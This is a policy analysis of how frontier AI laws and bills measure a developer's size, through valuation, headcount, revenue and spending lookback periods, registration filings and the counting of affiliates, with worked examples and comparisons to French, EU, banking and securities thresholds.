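Those companies had ways to stay under the threshold that an AI developer would lack, and more reason to use them. Insiders can reduce the float by buying shares, but this doesn't change total market capitalisation. The rules also measure the float on a single day of the year, so a company could time bad news to lower it. An auditor's fee is a large cost for a company worth $75 million, while publishing a safety framework is a small cost for a laboratory worth $1 billion.

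Jayapal's threshold would probably lead to far more avoidance than a disclosure law with the same threshold, because crossing it means needing a vote in Congress. A private laboratory could put off crossing it for a year or two by funding itself with convertible notes. A bill could reduce this by requiring a yearly independent appraisal of the whole company, with notes counted as if they had already become shares. The appraiser should work for the regulator, because a company that chooses its own has a strong incentive to pick one who tends to give low valuations.

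## Headcount

Headcount is the number of people who work for a company. None of the American frontier AI laws and bills uses it to decide which developers are large. The European Union's AI Act uses it, along with financial limits, to decide which companies are small enough for lighter duties. A law that uses headcount must define who counts as staff and when to count them, and either choice can move a company across the threshold.

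### Four counts of one workforce

Some laws count each part-time worker as one person, while others count full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. A law can use the number on a single day or an average over a year. It must also specify whether to count agency workers, whom a staffing firm employs and hires out.

Suppose a company has 200 full-time and 40 half-time employees all year, and hires 60 more full-time employees on 1 October. It also uses 30 full-time agency workers throughout the year.

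| Method | Calculation | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on 31 December | 200 + 40 + 60 | 300 |
| Average of heads at the end of each quarter | (240 + 240 + 240 + 300) ÷ 4 | 255 |
| Full-time equivalents over the year | 200 + 20 + 15 | 235 |
| Full-time equivalents, with agency workers | 235 + 30 | 265 |

If the threshold is 250, the company falls below it on one count and above it on the other three. The snapshot includes all the autumn hires, but a company could avoid this by delaying them until January. The averages are harder to manipulate by timing hires, but they lag behind the current headcount of a fast-growing company.

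*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) explains that France uses several of these methods at once. On tax returns, firms report the average of their headcounts at the end of each quarter, excluding agency workers. Labour law uses full-time equivalents and includes agency workers and contractors' staff who have spent long enough on the company's premises, in proportion to their time there.

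An AI developer can hire other firms to grade its models' answers or test its models for dangerous abilities. If the law doesn't count those firms' workers, the developer can lower its headcount by moving work to them.

### The European definition of a small company

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003) sets the EU's standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME). An SME has fewer than 250 staff and meets at least one of two financial limits, on yearly turnover or on balance sheet total (the value of its assets). In 2025 the Commission added the small mid-cap, a category for somewhat larger companies. The Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce quotes the limits for this category.

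| Category | Staff | Turnover limit | Balance sheet limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Fewer than 10 | €2 million | €2 million |
| Small | Fewer than 50 | €10 million | €10 million |
| Medium-sized | Fewer than 250 | €50 million | €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 | €150 million | €129 million |

The definition counts staff in annual work units. One unit is a person who works full time for the whole year, and anyone who works less counts as a fraction. Owner-managers count, as do partners who work regularly in the business, while apprentices and time on parental leave do not. A company's status changes only after it has been on the other side of a limit for two accounting years in a row. A company in a group must also add some or all of the staff of related companies.

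Under the European Commission's *User guide to the SME Definition* (2020), national law determines whether independent contractors and agency workers are employees. Two companies with identical workforces in different member states could therefore report different headcounts.

The Commission treats staff numbers as the main criterion and adds financial limits to capture a company's real scale. Companies can choose whether to meet the turnover limit or the balance sheet limit, because retailers and wholesalers tend to have higher turnover than manufacturers. That choice makes sense for those businesses but suits AI laboratories badly. An independent laboratory with 240 staff, €1 billion of investors' money in the bank and no sales would qualify as a medium-sized enterprise because its turnover is zero, even though its assets are about 23 times the balance sheet limit.

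### Lighter duties under the AI Act

The AI Act originally gave some relief to SMEs, and sometimes only to the smallest. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to widen that relief. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

Providers of high-risk AI systems must run a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for keeping the product within the rules. Previously only microenterprises could use a simplified version, but the new law offers it to all SMEs. According to *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), a guide from the trade association ACT, the law also lets small mid-caps file simpler technical documentation, scale their quality management to their size, and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes,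 where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

Portugal Global reports that the Commission created the mid-cap category because companies faced a sudden increase in duties when they passed 250 staff, a "cliff-edge" that could discourage them from growing. The new category moves much of that increase to 750 staff, a size few companies reach. According to EUbusiness, the EU has about 25.85 million companies, of which 43,420 are large, and roughly 38,000 of those will become small mid-caps. That leaves about 5,400 large companies, or one in 5,000 EU companies.

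The limit may rise again in other EU laws. Member states wanted 1,000 staff, with €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States want to broaden definition of 'small mid-caps'*. European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)* (2026) reports that negotiators for the member states and the Parliament provisionally agreed on 1,000 staff in June 2026. That agreement belongs to a separate package of laws. The AI omnibus ties its definition to the Commission's 2025 recommendation, so the AI Act's limit will probably stay at 750 unless the Commission revises the recommendation.

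### What French firms do at 50 employees

French companies with at least 50 employees must set up a profit-sharing scheme and a works council, an elected body that represents staff. Far more companies report 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used that pattern to estimate what the duties cost. In their model, a firm chooses the number of workers, *n*, that gives it the highest profit:

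Profit with up to 49 workers = αf(*n*) − *wn*

Profit with 50 or more = αf(*n*) − τ*wn* − F

Here α is the manager's ability, f(*n*) is output, which rises more slowly as the firm adds workers, and *w* is the wage. The duties raise the cost of each worker by a factor τ and add a fixed cost F. A firm that would otherwise have 52 workers can make more profit by staying at 49. In one of the paper's examples, the duties cost 1% of wages plus a fixed 7% of one worker's wage, and no firm chooses a size between 50 and 59. Larger firms accept the cost but hire fewer people than they otherwise would.

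Like the Spanish study of revenue, Garicano and colleagues compared the actual number of firms at each size with a smooth curve (a power law), using French data from 1995 to 2007. They used the shortfall in firms well above 50 workers to estimate the cost per worker, which was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm with 60 workers who each earn €50,000, that is €69,000 a year. They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, compared with 1.3% if wages were fully flexible. The loss is larger because French wages are slow to fall, so the duties reduce employment.

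Their estimate relies mainly on the staff numbers that employers enter in their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, checked those numbers against payroll records, which employers file for each worker so that the social security system can calculate benefits such as pensions. The records give every job's start date, end date and hours. When the researchers used them to calculate the same quarter-end average that the tax return asks for, the spike at 49 employees disappeared.

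The researchers then compared the two figures firm by firm for 2002 to 2015. Only 10% to 20% of firms reported exactly the number in the payroll records, and many errors were probably innocent. But the share of firms that reported too few staff jumped from about 50% to 70% around the 50-employee line. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to under-report by exactly one, firms with 51 by exactly two, and so on. Traces of the pattern remained more than 20 employees above the line. If inaccurate payroll figures explained the pattern, there should also have been a matching spike of firms that over-reported by one at 48 employees, but there was none.

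Reporting fewer employees on the tax form seems to have helped firms avoid legal obligations. The share of firms with a works council in the following year rose from about 25% to 60% when the reported number of employees passed 49. It barely changed when the number of full-time equivalents in the payroll records passed 49, although that measure is close to the one the law uses. Profit-sharing followed the same pattern.

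Under-reporting of headcount weakens the claim that the 50-employee line costs France 3.4% of GDP, since many firms above the line were not complying, and firms that under-reported grew about as fast as similar firms that did not. It doesn't show that the cost is small for firms that do comply. Garicano and colleagues tested versions of their model that allow for evasion and found that their results held. The evidence of misreporting is stronger than the evidence on total cost, because misreporting appears directly in two sets of records about the same firms.

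### What the two sets of records mean for a regulator

French employers risked little by writing 49 on the tax form, because the number did not affect their tax and inspectors therefore had no reason to check it. A false payroll record, by contrast, could bring heavy fines, and inspectors looked for undeclared workers. A regulator should therefore take headcount from payroll filings, or at least compare a company's own declaration with them. The EU definition lets companies declare their own figures, subject to later checks, and the French experience suggests that authorities need to check them routinely.

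The reported headcount also mattered because it was usually the only figure a union could see when looking for companies without a works council. If a regulator publishes a list of covered companies based on what they report, journalists and employees will be misled by the same error.

Payroll records list agency workers under the staffing firm that pays them, so Askenazy and colleagues treat their own count as a minimum. A regulator of AI developers would also need contractors' invoices, and payroll filings from every country where a developer has an office. Companies in France that misreported their headcount were mostly off by a few employees, so these checks matter most for companies close to the threshold.

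### Headcount as a measure of frontier AI

A developer's ability to build powerful models depends more on its computing power than on its number of employees. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, enough to pay about 36,000 people for those six months at $500,000 a year each.

Headcount also doesn't have to grow in proportion to model size. A team that trains a model on 10,000 chips can reuse much of the code it wrote for 1,000, although it will need more engineers to deal with failures. If it rents the chips, the cloud company employs the technicians who maintain them. A laboratory with 200 staff could therefore train a frontier model, while a consulting firm with 50,000 may never train a large one.

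AI systems make headcount a worse measure of size because they can now write code, run tests and carry out experiments that a developer would otherwise hire people to do. Suppose a laboratory has 260 staff who cost $500,000 each. Twenty engineers leave, and the laboratory spends the $10 million saved on AI agents to do their work. Its research spending stays the same and its compute spending rises by $10 million, but its headcount falls to 240. If the threshold were 250 staff, the laboratory would escape coverage by automating its research, which is one of the developments that worry lawmakers most.

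The 2026 evidence on how far computing has replaced staff work is incomplete. Anthropic's filing, for example, does not show how much of the company's computing did so. Lawmakers already expect AI systems to do more of this work, and both Trahan's outline and the Sanders and Casar bill address AI that speeds up AI research.

Counting AI agents as staff would be difficult because an agent does no fixed amount of work. A developer can run one agent for ten hours or ten agents for one hour, and a better model may do in an hour what an older one did in a day. The practical way to measure agents' work is by the computing it uses, which a compute-spending metric already does.

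### Where a staff count is still useful

Headcount is a reasonable guide to how much paperwork a company can handle. A company with eight employees may have to take an engineer off the product to write a compliance report, while one with 800 probably already has people who do such work. A small company can also work out its headcount easily, at least if it has few part-time or agency workers.

The European Commission's proposed change to data-protection law, as published on EU Monitor, would exempt organisations with fewer than 750 staff from keeping certain records unless their use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people. The high-risk exception matters because a small organisation can still do a lot of harm.

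A frontier AI law could follow the same approach by letting developers with fewer than 50 staff file shorter documents if their research spending is also low. Without the spending condition, a laboratory with 40 staff and $500 million of computing would qualify, although it could easily afford a compliance team. Incident reporting requirements should stay the same for small developers, since a serious accident matters just as much when a small company causes it.

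Payroll records can also help a regulator check research spending. If a developer reports $60 million in research salaries and its payroll lists 400 researchers, the average salary is $150,000. That would be low for a frontier laboratory, and the regulator could ask whether the developer had booked some of the researchers' pay under another heading.

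## When a company counts as over the line, and how a regulator finds out

A size test needs a time period as well as an amount. SB 53 measures size over the previous calendar year and the FRONTIER Act over the previous 36 months, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause also counts plans for the current year. As a result, one of these rules can cover a fast-growing laboratory more than a year before another rule does. The regulator also has to find out that a company is covered, and most of the American rules rely on the company to report it.

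### One laboratory under three rules

Suppose a laboratory opens at the start of year 1 and soon begins training a model with more than 10^26 operations, so whether it is covered depends only on the size tests. Its revenue and spending are each spread evenly within each year. All its research spending goes to general-purpose models, so both spending definitions count it in full. The figures are in millions of dollars.

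| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Research spending | 400 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Research spending per month | 33 | 67 | 167 |

The three rules cover it from three different dates.

| Rule | Covers the laboratory from | Research spending by then |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | 1 October of year 2 | $1.0 billion |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan clause | 1 January of year 3 | $1.2 billion |
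| SB 53 | 1 January of year 4 | $3.2 billion |

Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer adds up its figures on the first day of every month. The laboratory spends $400 million in year 1 and $800 million in year 2, so by 1 October of year 2 it has spent exactly $1 billion. Its revenue by then is $225 million, above the $50 million floor. The bill covers spending of "not less than" $1 billion, so the laboratory qualifies that day. If the bill said "more than", the laboratory would qualify a month later. If the law has been in force for over a year, the laboratory must publish its safety framework within 90 days, by 30 December.

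The revenue floor can delay coverage. If the laboratory had sold nothing until year 3, it would have met the spending test on the same date but the revenue test only after its first month of sales. Its coverage would have started on 1 February of year 3, four months later.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold is $1 billion in a single year, counting either past or planned spending. At the start of year 2, the laboratory has spent $400 million in the past year and plans to spend $800 million in the next, so it is not covered. At the start of year 3, it has spent $800 million and plans to spend $2 billion, so its planned spending makes it covered. If only past spending counted, coverage would begin a year later. The date therefore depends on an internal budget. If the laboratory had budgeted $950 million in January and raised the figure above $1 billion in May, it could argue that the planned-spending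 clause applied only from May.

SB 53 covers the laboratory last. The laboratory's revenue for year 2 is $300 million, so it stays below the line for all of year 3, even though its revenue for that year reaches $500 million by the end of February. Coverage begins ten months later, on 1 January of year 4.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that the draft used revenue in the prior calendar year, with thresholds of $50 million for any frontier developer and $500 million for a large one. Under that draft, the laboratory would have counted as large from 1 January of year 4, as in California. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, brought the date forward by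 15 months.

A shorter lookback period can still produce early coverage if the threshold is low enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposes covering developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier model training in the preceding 12 months, or that have $500 million in annual AI revenue. If a quarter of the laboratory's research spending went to such computing, the spending test would cover it from 1 January of year 2, earlier than any of the other rules. If only a tenth did, coverage would start on 1 March of year 3. The definition of training could therefore move the coverage date by 14 months, and New York's first definition led to the same dispute over what counts as training.

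The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion line is also lower than it looks, because it covers three years of spending, or an average of $333 million a year. A developer that spends a steady $340 million a year crosses it at the end of its third year, but would stay far below a line of $1 billion a year.

### A single day, a total or an average

Single-day figures, which a law could use for headcount or valuation, are the easiest to manipulate.

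The best evidence on how companies respond to a measurement date comes from banking. International standards require the largest banks to hold extra capital, which rises in steps with a score for how much damage their failure would do. Much of that score has been based on year-end balance sheets. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found that these banks cut back a range of the scored activities at year-end, which lowered their capital requirements. The cuts were larger at banks that had more to gain or whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which sets the standards, proposed using averages over the year instead.

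AI developers could do something similar if a law counted chips under contract on 31 December. A developer could let a short cloud contract lapse for the last week of the year and renew it in January. Losing a week of experiments would be minor compared with a year of heavier duties. The banking result doesn't show how many developers would do this, because extra capital costs a bank far more than a safety framework costs a developer.

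A yearly total is harder to manipulate, but a company can still move transactions from one year to the next. Suppose a developer delivers services worth $520 million every year, under a $500 million line. In the first year, it can put off $20 million of deliveries until January and report exactly $500 million, which is not "in excess of" the line. The next year starts with the extra $20 million, so it must put off $40 million, and the year after that $60 million. Customers would soon notice the delays, so this works for only a year or two, and only for a developer whose sales have stopped growing.

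The same delay gains a developer much less under the FRONTIER Act, because the test repeats every month. A developer that pushes a $20 million invoice from September into October delays coverage by at most a month, unless it keeps postponing other costs.

Some laws use an average over several years. The US corporate minimum tax, which Congress enacted in 2022, applies to corporations whose adjusted accounting profit averages more than $1 billion a year over three years. Averaging keeps out a company that has one exceptional year between two poor ones, which is fair for a tax on large profits because a single good year doesn't make a company rich.

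An average suits a safety law less well. Suppose a developer spends $700 million on research in one year, $1.3 billion in the next and $700 million in the third. Its average is $900 million, so a three-year average test at $1 billion would leave it out. But it may have built its most dangerous model in the second year, and it would still have that model afterwards. A law on catastrophic risk should be based on peak spending. It could use the highest single year in the last three, which would cover this developer from the end of its second year. A running total like the FRONTIER Act's has much the same effect if the threshold is low, because a year of low spending doesn't reduce the total.

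### Dropping back below the line

A company near a line may cross it several times. If a developer's revenue is $510 million one year, $490 million the next and $520 million the year after, SB 53 imposes the large-developer duties, lifts them and imposes them again. The company would save little by dismantling its safety procedures for a year, but it could choose not to publish risk assessments for the models it released that year.

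US securities rules keep companies near a threshold from repeatedly switching categories by setting a second, lower line for leaving. Under the rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, a company becomes a "large accelerated filer", with the shortest reporting deadlines, once its public float reaches $700 million, and keeps that status until its float falls below $560 million. A company that has qualified therefore stays in the category if its float moves between $680 million and $720 million. The European definition of a small company has a similar effect, because a company changes category only after two consecutive years on the other side of the limit.

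None of the frontier AI rules has a separate exit line, but their lookback periods also keep a company covered for a while after it shrinks. Suppose the example laboratory stops all research and all sales at the end of year 3. SB 53 and the Ball and Ramakrishnan clause both cover it until 1 January of year 5, because of what it earned and spent in year 3. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 36-month total on 1 July of year 6 still includes the last six months of year 3, which come to $1 billion. The laboratory leaves the "large" tier only on 1 August of year 6, two years and seven months after it stopped.

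That slow exit seems right for a law about dangerous models. A developer that has run out of money still holds its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and may have fewer people guarding them. SB 53 could do something similar with a 20% gap like the securities rule's, so that a developer that has passed $500 million stays covered until its revenue falls below $400 million. A simpler rule would keep a developer covered as long as it holds or sells a frontier model it trained while it was large.

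### Who can move the line

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal institute's comment on the state's expert report, argues that a law must set some threshold even though every threshold will become obsolete, so definitions should be quick and easy to update. The comment is mainly about computing thresholds, but monetary thresholds also go out of date, and two forces push them in opposite directions.

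Suppose inflation runs at 3% a year, while the cost of building a model of a given ability halves every year. After three years, a $1 billion threshold would have to rise to about $1.09 billion to keep the same purchasing power. It would have to fall to $125 million to keep covering developers that can build the same model.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the lines, but Congress would have to pass a new law to lower them. After each regular review, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would publish a decision with reasons. The Under Secretary would have to consider gains in algorithms and hardware, changes in the cost of training, and inflation. The first two are mostly reasons to lower the lines. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule, and duties that arose before then would still stand.

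Letting officials raise the lines but not lower them protects small developers from being brought under heavy duties without a vote. That is a weak defence of the limit in this bill because its standard is absolute. The lines are supposed to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and a model that could help kill 50 people does not become safer when more companies can afford to build it.

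California has a different aim. SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to review the definitions, with the goal that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers at the frontier, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. That standard is relative, so the line can reasonably rise if the leading laboratories keep getting richer.

When the department recommends a change, it must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align with any federal definition, as far as that fits the purposes of the state law. It must also prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know its status before it starts to train or deploy a model.

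These aims favour different rules. SB 53's revenue test gives early notice, because a developer knows on 1 January how the law will treat it for the whole year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the example laboratory could start a training run in August of year 2 as a smaller developer and finish it in November as a large one. But outsiders struggle to verify a private company's revenue, as the trouble over leaked figures showed. The instruction to align with federal law could matter most. If Congress passes a federal minimum that leaves state laws standing, the department would have to consider recommending the federal tests for California too.

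The department accepted public comments for its first report until the end of May 2026. As of early August, California's page for tracking the report, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing. The department does not seem to have published the report by early December, a few weeks before the deadline.

Legislators would have to pass any change, and they may turn to other parts of the law first. In November, Governor Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts, including a state power to shut down dangerous systems and mandatory independent audits. The recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* do not include a change to the $500 million line. One would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which would help a regulator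 measure their size.

### How the regulator learns who is covered

Under SB 53, companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises businesses to compare their models and revenue with the definitions, and to repeat the comparison as the definitions change. A developer that concludes it is below the line does not have to report this to anyone. California has no register of large developers, and the law does not require companies to file a statement of their revenue.

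*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risk and disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims. But the law relies on trust, with little checking, to establish which companies it covers. Officials can see that a developer has published no framework or has not sent its regular summaries of internal risk, but they can't tell from either whether the company broke the law or was too small for it to apply.

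New York bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file, according to Morrison Foerster. The statement lists the company's names, its addresses and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. If the developer or its parent is listed on a stock exchange, the developer names only owners of 50% or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership or other important facts change. The regulator publishes a list of developers that have filed.

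The FRONTIER Act's registry has nearly the same contents. A large developer must file within 90 days of first qualifying, or a year after the law passes if that is later, and must renew the filing every year.

Neither filing includes the number that decides coverage. A developer that files admits that it is large, but one that doesn't file leaves no record of how it calculated that number. The ownership lists could show that a small laboratory belongs to a much richer company whose revenue counts towards the threshold, but only laboratories that already accept they are large have to submit the lists.

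Frontier developers of every size must publish a transparency report with each new model. Regulators can narrow their search to the companies that publish these reports but are not on the large-developer list, and there should be few of them. This method misses a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own use, because it has released nothing and so does not have to publish a report.

An easy way to close the gap would be to have every frontier developer file its size figure once a year, with a short note on how it calculated it, whether or not it thinks it is over the line. New York may not need a new law for this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator can make rules as needed to carry out the RAISE Act, while the agency in charge of California's law has no such broad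 power. Morrison Foerster adds that the New York regulator may impose further reporting requirements. A rule requiring the yearly filing could also define "gross revenues."

Status under the RAISE Act changes on 1 January, but auditors usually finish a company's accounts weeks or months later. A developer with about $500 million in revenue therefore has to decide whether to file before it has an audited figure. A rule could let it file on its own estimate and correct it when the audit is done.

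### Burden of proof and the price of silence

In a civil case over any of the American rules, the government would normally have to prove that the developer was over the line. That is hard with a spending test because most of the records are inside the company. Prosecutors can demand documents once they have sued, but they need grounds to sue, and the FRONTIER Act's new office would have no subpoena power to help find them.

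Europe's Digital Markets Act puts more of the work on the company. A firm that meets the act's thresholds must notify the European Commission within two months, and is then presumed to be a gatekeeper unless it can show otherwise. Firms sometimes succeed, as in September 2023, when the Commission exempted Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser from the duties although they had passed the thresholds. If a firm doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper.

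That presumption concerns the firm's market position, not the numbers themselves, and American frontier laws have nothing like it. A frontier developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million, however dangerous its models are, and it can't escape that status by showing that they are harmless. This makes the American tests simpler and the accuracy of the revenue figure more important.

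The penalties for not filing also differ.

| Rule | What the company must file | Penalty for a missing or false filing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nothing about its size | None for size; up to $1 million for each violation of the duties it skipped |
| RAISE Act | Disclosure statement every two years | $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus unpaid fees; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for false statements |
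| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure statement every year | $10,000 a day |
| Digital Markets Act | Notification within two months | Up to 1% of worldwide yearly turnover |

A year without filing would cost a developer $365,000 in New York and $3.65 million under the federal bill. The European maximum penalty is €100 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. The New York penalty is too small to worry a company with over $500 million in revenue, and might be less than the company would spend on lawyers to dispute whether it is covered.

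The larger penalties in the federal bill are for breaching the duties themselves. A developer that wrongly thinks it is below the line will also have no published framework and no auditor. The bill allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so 100 days without a framework could cost up to $100 million. It excuses honest mistakes in a model's transparency report, but not false information in the registry. A developer near the line therefore has good reason to file when in doubt, provided it thinks someone will check.

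A frontier AI law could use the European method for size figures. It could presume that a developer is over the line if outside evidence suggests so, such as a cloud provider's report of the developer's chip-hours or the developer's own announcement of a run rate above $500 million. The developer could then rebut the presumption with audited accounts. An honest company could do this easily, since it already keeps the accounts, and the government would no longer have to prove a figure that only the company can calculate.

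## Counting affiliates and subsidiaries

Many frontier developers belong to a larger group or have a technology company as a major shareholder. A size test therefore has to specify whose revenue and spending count towards the threshold. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add the figures of a developer's "affiliates", meaning companies connected to it by control, but neither defines control.

### Two definitions of an affiliate

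SB 53, in the text at Counsel Stack, defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". This covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, however many holding companies lie between them.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has narrower wording. An entity is an affiliate if it "controls another entity through an intermediary", if it "is through such intermediary controlled by such other entity", or if the two are under common control through an intermediary. The definition never mentions direct control, so read literally, it leaves out the most common case, a parent that directly owns a subsidiary.

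Suppose a laboratory has $20 million in revenue and $300 million in AI development spending over 36 months. Its parent has $2 billion in revenue and has spent $900 million on AI. Their combined $2.02 billion in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending pass both tests for the "large" tier. Under the literal text, however, the parent does not count if it holds the laboratory's shares directly, so the laboratory stays out of the tier. Placing an empty holding company between them would make the parent count, and the laboratory would be covered.

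Congress should fix this in the bill rather than leave it to the courts. A court could treat it as a drafting mistake, because there is no obvious reason to want that result. But judges are often reluctant to add words to a law that punishes people, and this bill carries penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The gap was already in the June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has the same three clauses. Affiliates mattered more in that draft, because their revenue also counted towards the $50 million floor for being a frontier developer. The sponsors replaced the size tests in July but kept the faulty definition. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates" and does not explain the term. By the end of November Trahan had not released the text of her revised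 bill, according to Broadband Breakfast, so no public version corrects the wording. Copying SB 53's phrase would correct it.

### What counts as control

Other laws have had to decide when one company controls another, and they draw the line in different places.

| Rule | When one company controls or is tied to another | Figures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| US merger filing rules | 50% or more of the votes, or the contractual right to name at least half the board | All |
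| US tax rules for grouping companies | More than 50% of the votes or of the value | All |
| US securities rules | Power to direct management and policies, with no percentage | Depends on the rule that uses the term |
| US bank holding company rules | 25% of any class of voting shares, power to elect most of the board, or a controlling influence | None; the test decides whom the Federal Reserve supervises |
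| EU small-company definition, "linked" | A majority of the votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or dominant influence by contract | All |
| EU small-company definition, "partner" | At least 25% of the capital or votes, without being linked | A share in proportion to the stake |

The two American majority tests give different results when two companies own a joint venture equally, because both owners control it under the merger rules and neither does under the tax rules.

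Bank rules go furthest beyond counting voting shares in deciding who controls a company. An investor with 25% of a class of voting shares has control by statute. Below that, the Federal Reserve presumes control when the investor also has certain other ties to the company. For example, a 10% stake in a class of voting shares is enough if the investor's business with the company makes up 5% or more of the company's yearly revenue or expenses. The Federal Reserve also presumes control when an investor holds a third of the total equity, whether or not the shares carry votes.

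The EU's partner category makes the jump at 50% smaller. If an investor with €100 million in turnover holds 30% of a company, €30 million counts towards the company's turnover. The rule still jumps at 25%, since a 24% stake adds nothing.

None of the frontier AI laws or bills adopts any of these tests. A court interpreting SB 53 would probably start from the securities definition, because SB 53's wording closely follows the definition of an affiliate in the same securities rules. California's Corporations Code also generally defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, but for a few purposes it requires more than 50% of the votes. Under the general test, a holder of 35% might control a company whose other shares are widely scattered, while a holder of 45% might not if someone else has 55%. The general test is sensible, but a developer can't work out who has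 control from a list of shareholders.

### Five developers and their owners

The table applies three of these tests to five developers and shows whose figures each test would add. The holdings for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic are the latest public ones, but those for DeepSeek and OpenAI are older and have probably changed.

| Developer | Main outside or parent holding | Majority test adds | Bank-style influence test adds | EU-style test adds |
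|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, 100% | Alphabet | Alphabet | Alphabet |
| xAI | SpaceX, 100% | SpaceX | SpaceX, perhaps Tesla | SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, about 84% in 2024 | High-Flyer | High-Flyer | High-Flyer, only if the two work in neighbouring markets |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, about 27% in October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation, perhaps Microsoft | OpenAI Foundation, and 27% of Microsoft if its stake is still at least 25% |
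| Anthropic | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7% | Neither | Probably neither | Neither |

#### Google DeepMind and xAI

Alphabet, Google's parent, owns all of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, so every test counts all of Alphabet's revenue and AI spending. The FRONTIER Act's literal wording works here only because Alphabet happens to hold Google through an intermediary, XXVI Holdings.

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. xAI's size therefore includes SpaceX's revenue from rocket launches and satellite internet, along with advertising revenue from the social network X, which xAI had already absorbed. The rent Anthropic pays SpaceX for data-centre capacity also counts, because Anthropic is not an affiliate of SpaceX. If SpaceX trains the models itself rather than through a subsidiary, SpaceX is the developer and all of this is its own revenue.

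Elon Musk also runs Tesla, where he has well under half the votes. A majority test would not count Tesla's revenue toward xAI's. Under a test of actual influence, a regulator could argue that Musk controls both companies and that Tesla's revenue therefore counts toward xAI's.

SB 53 uses 2025 revenue to decide xAI's status for 2026, but SpaceX did not yet own xAI in 2025. The statute does not specify whether "affiliates" means the affiliates a developer had in that year or those it has now. If Musk already controlled both companies, they were affiliates before SpaceX bought xAI, and the date makes no difference. The date can matter in an ordinary takeover. If a company that has spent $500 million on AI over three years buys a laboratory that has spent $600 million, they pass the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion line on the day of the purchase, or many months later if only spending since the purchase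 counts. Counting all of the buyer's past spending is better, because the laboratory can use the buyer's experience and chips at once.

#### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund manager, founded and funded DeepSeek but is not its formal parent. Chinese company records from 2024 showed that Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded and controls High-Flyer, held about 84% of DeepSeek through other entities. New investors may have reduced his share since, but they would need to hold about 40% of the enlarged company to reduce it below half.

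High-Flyer and DeepSeek are therefore sister companies, and SB 53 counts both because its definition includes common control. The EU definition is narrower. When two companies are connected only through a person, it links them only if they work in the same market or in directly adjacent markets in a supply chain, so it may not link High-Flyer, a hedge fund manager, with DeepSeek, an AI laboratory.

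If High-Flyer's revenue counts toward DeepSeek's, DeepSeek's status could depend on the stock market. Suppose High-Flyer manages $10 billion for its clients and charges 1% of the assets plus 20% of any gains. Only these fees are High-Flyer's revenue, since the assets and the rest of the gains belong to the clients. In a year when its funds rise 10%, it earns $300 million. In a year when they rise 30%, it earns $700 million, which alone exceeds California's threshold. DeepSeek would then owe the heavier duties the following year, provided it has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

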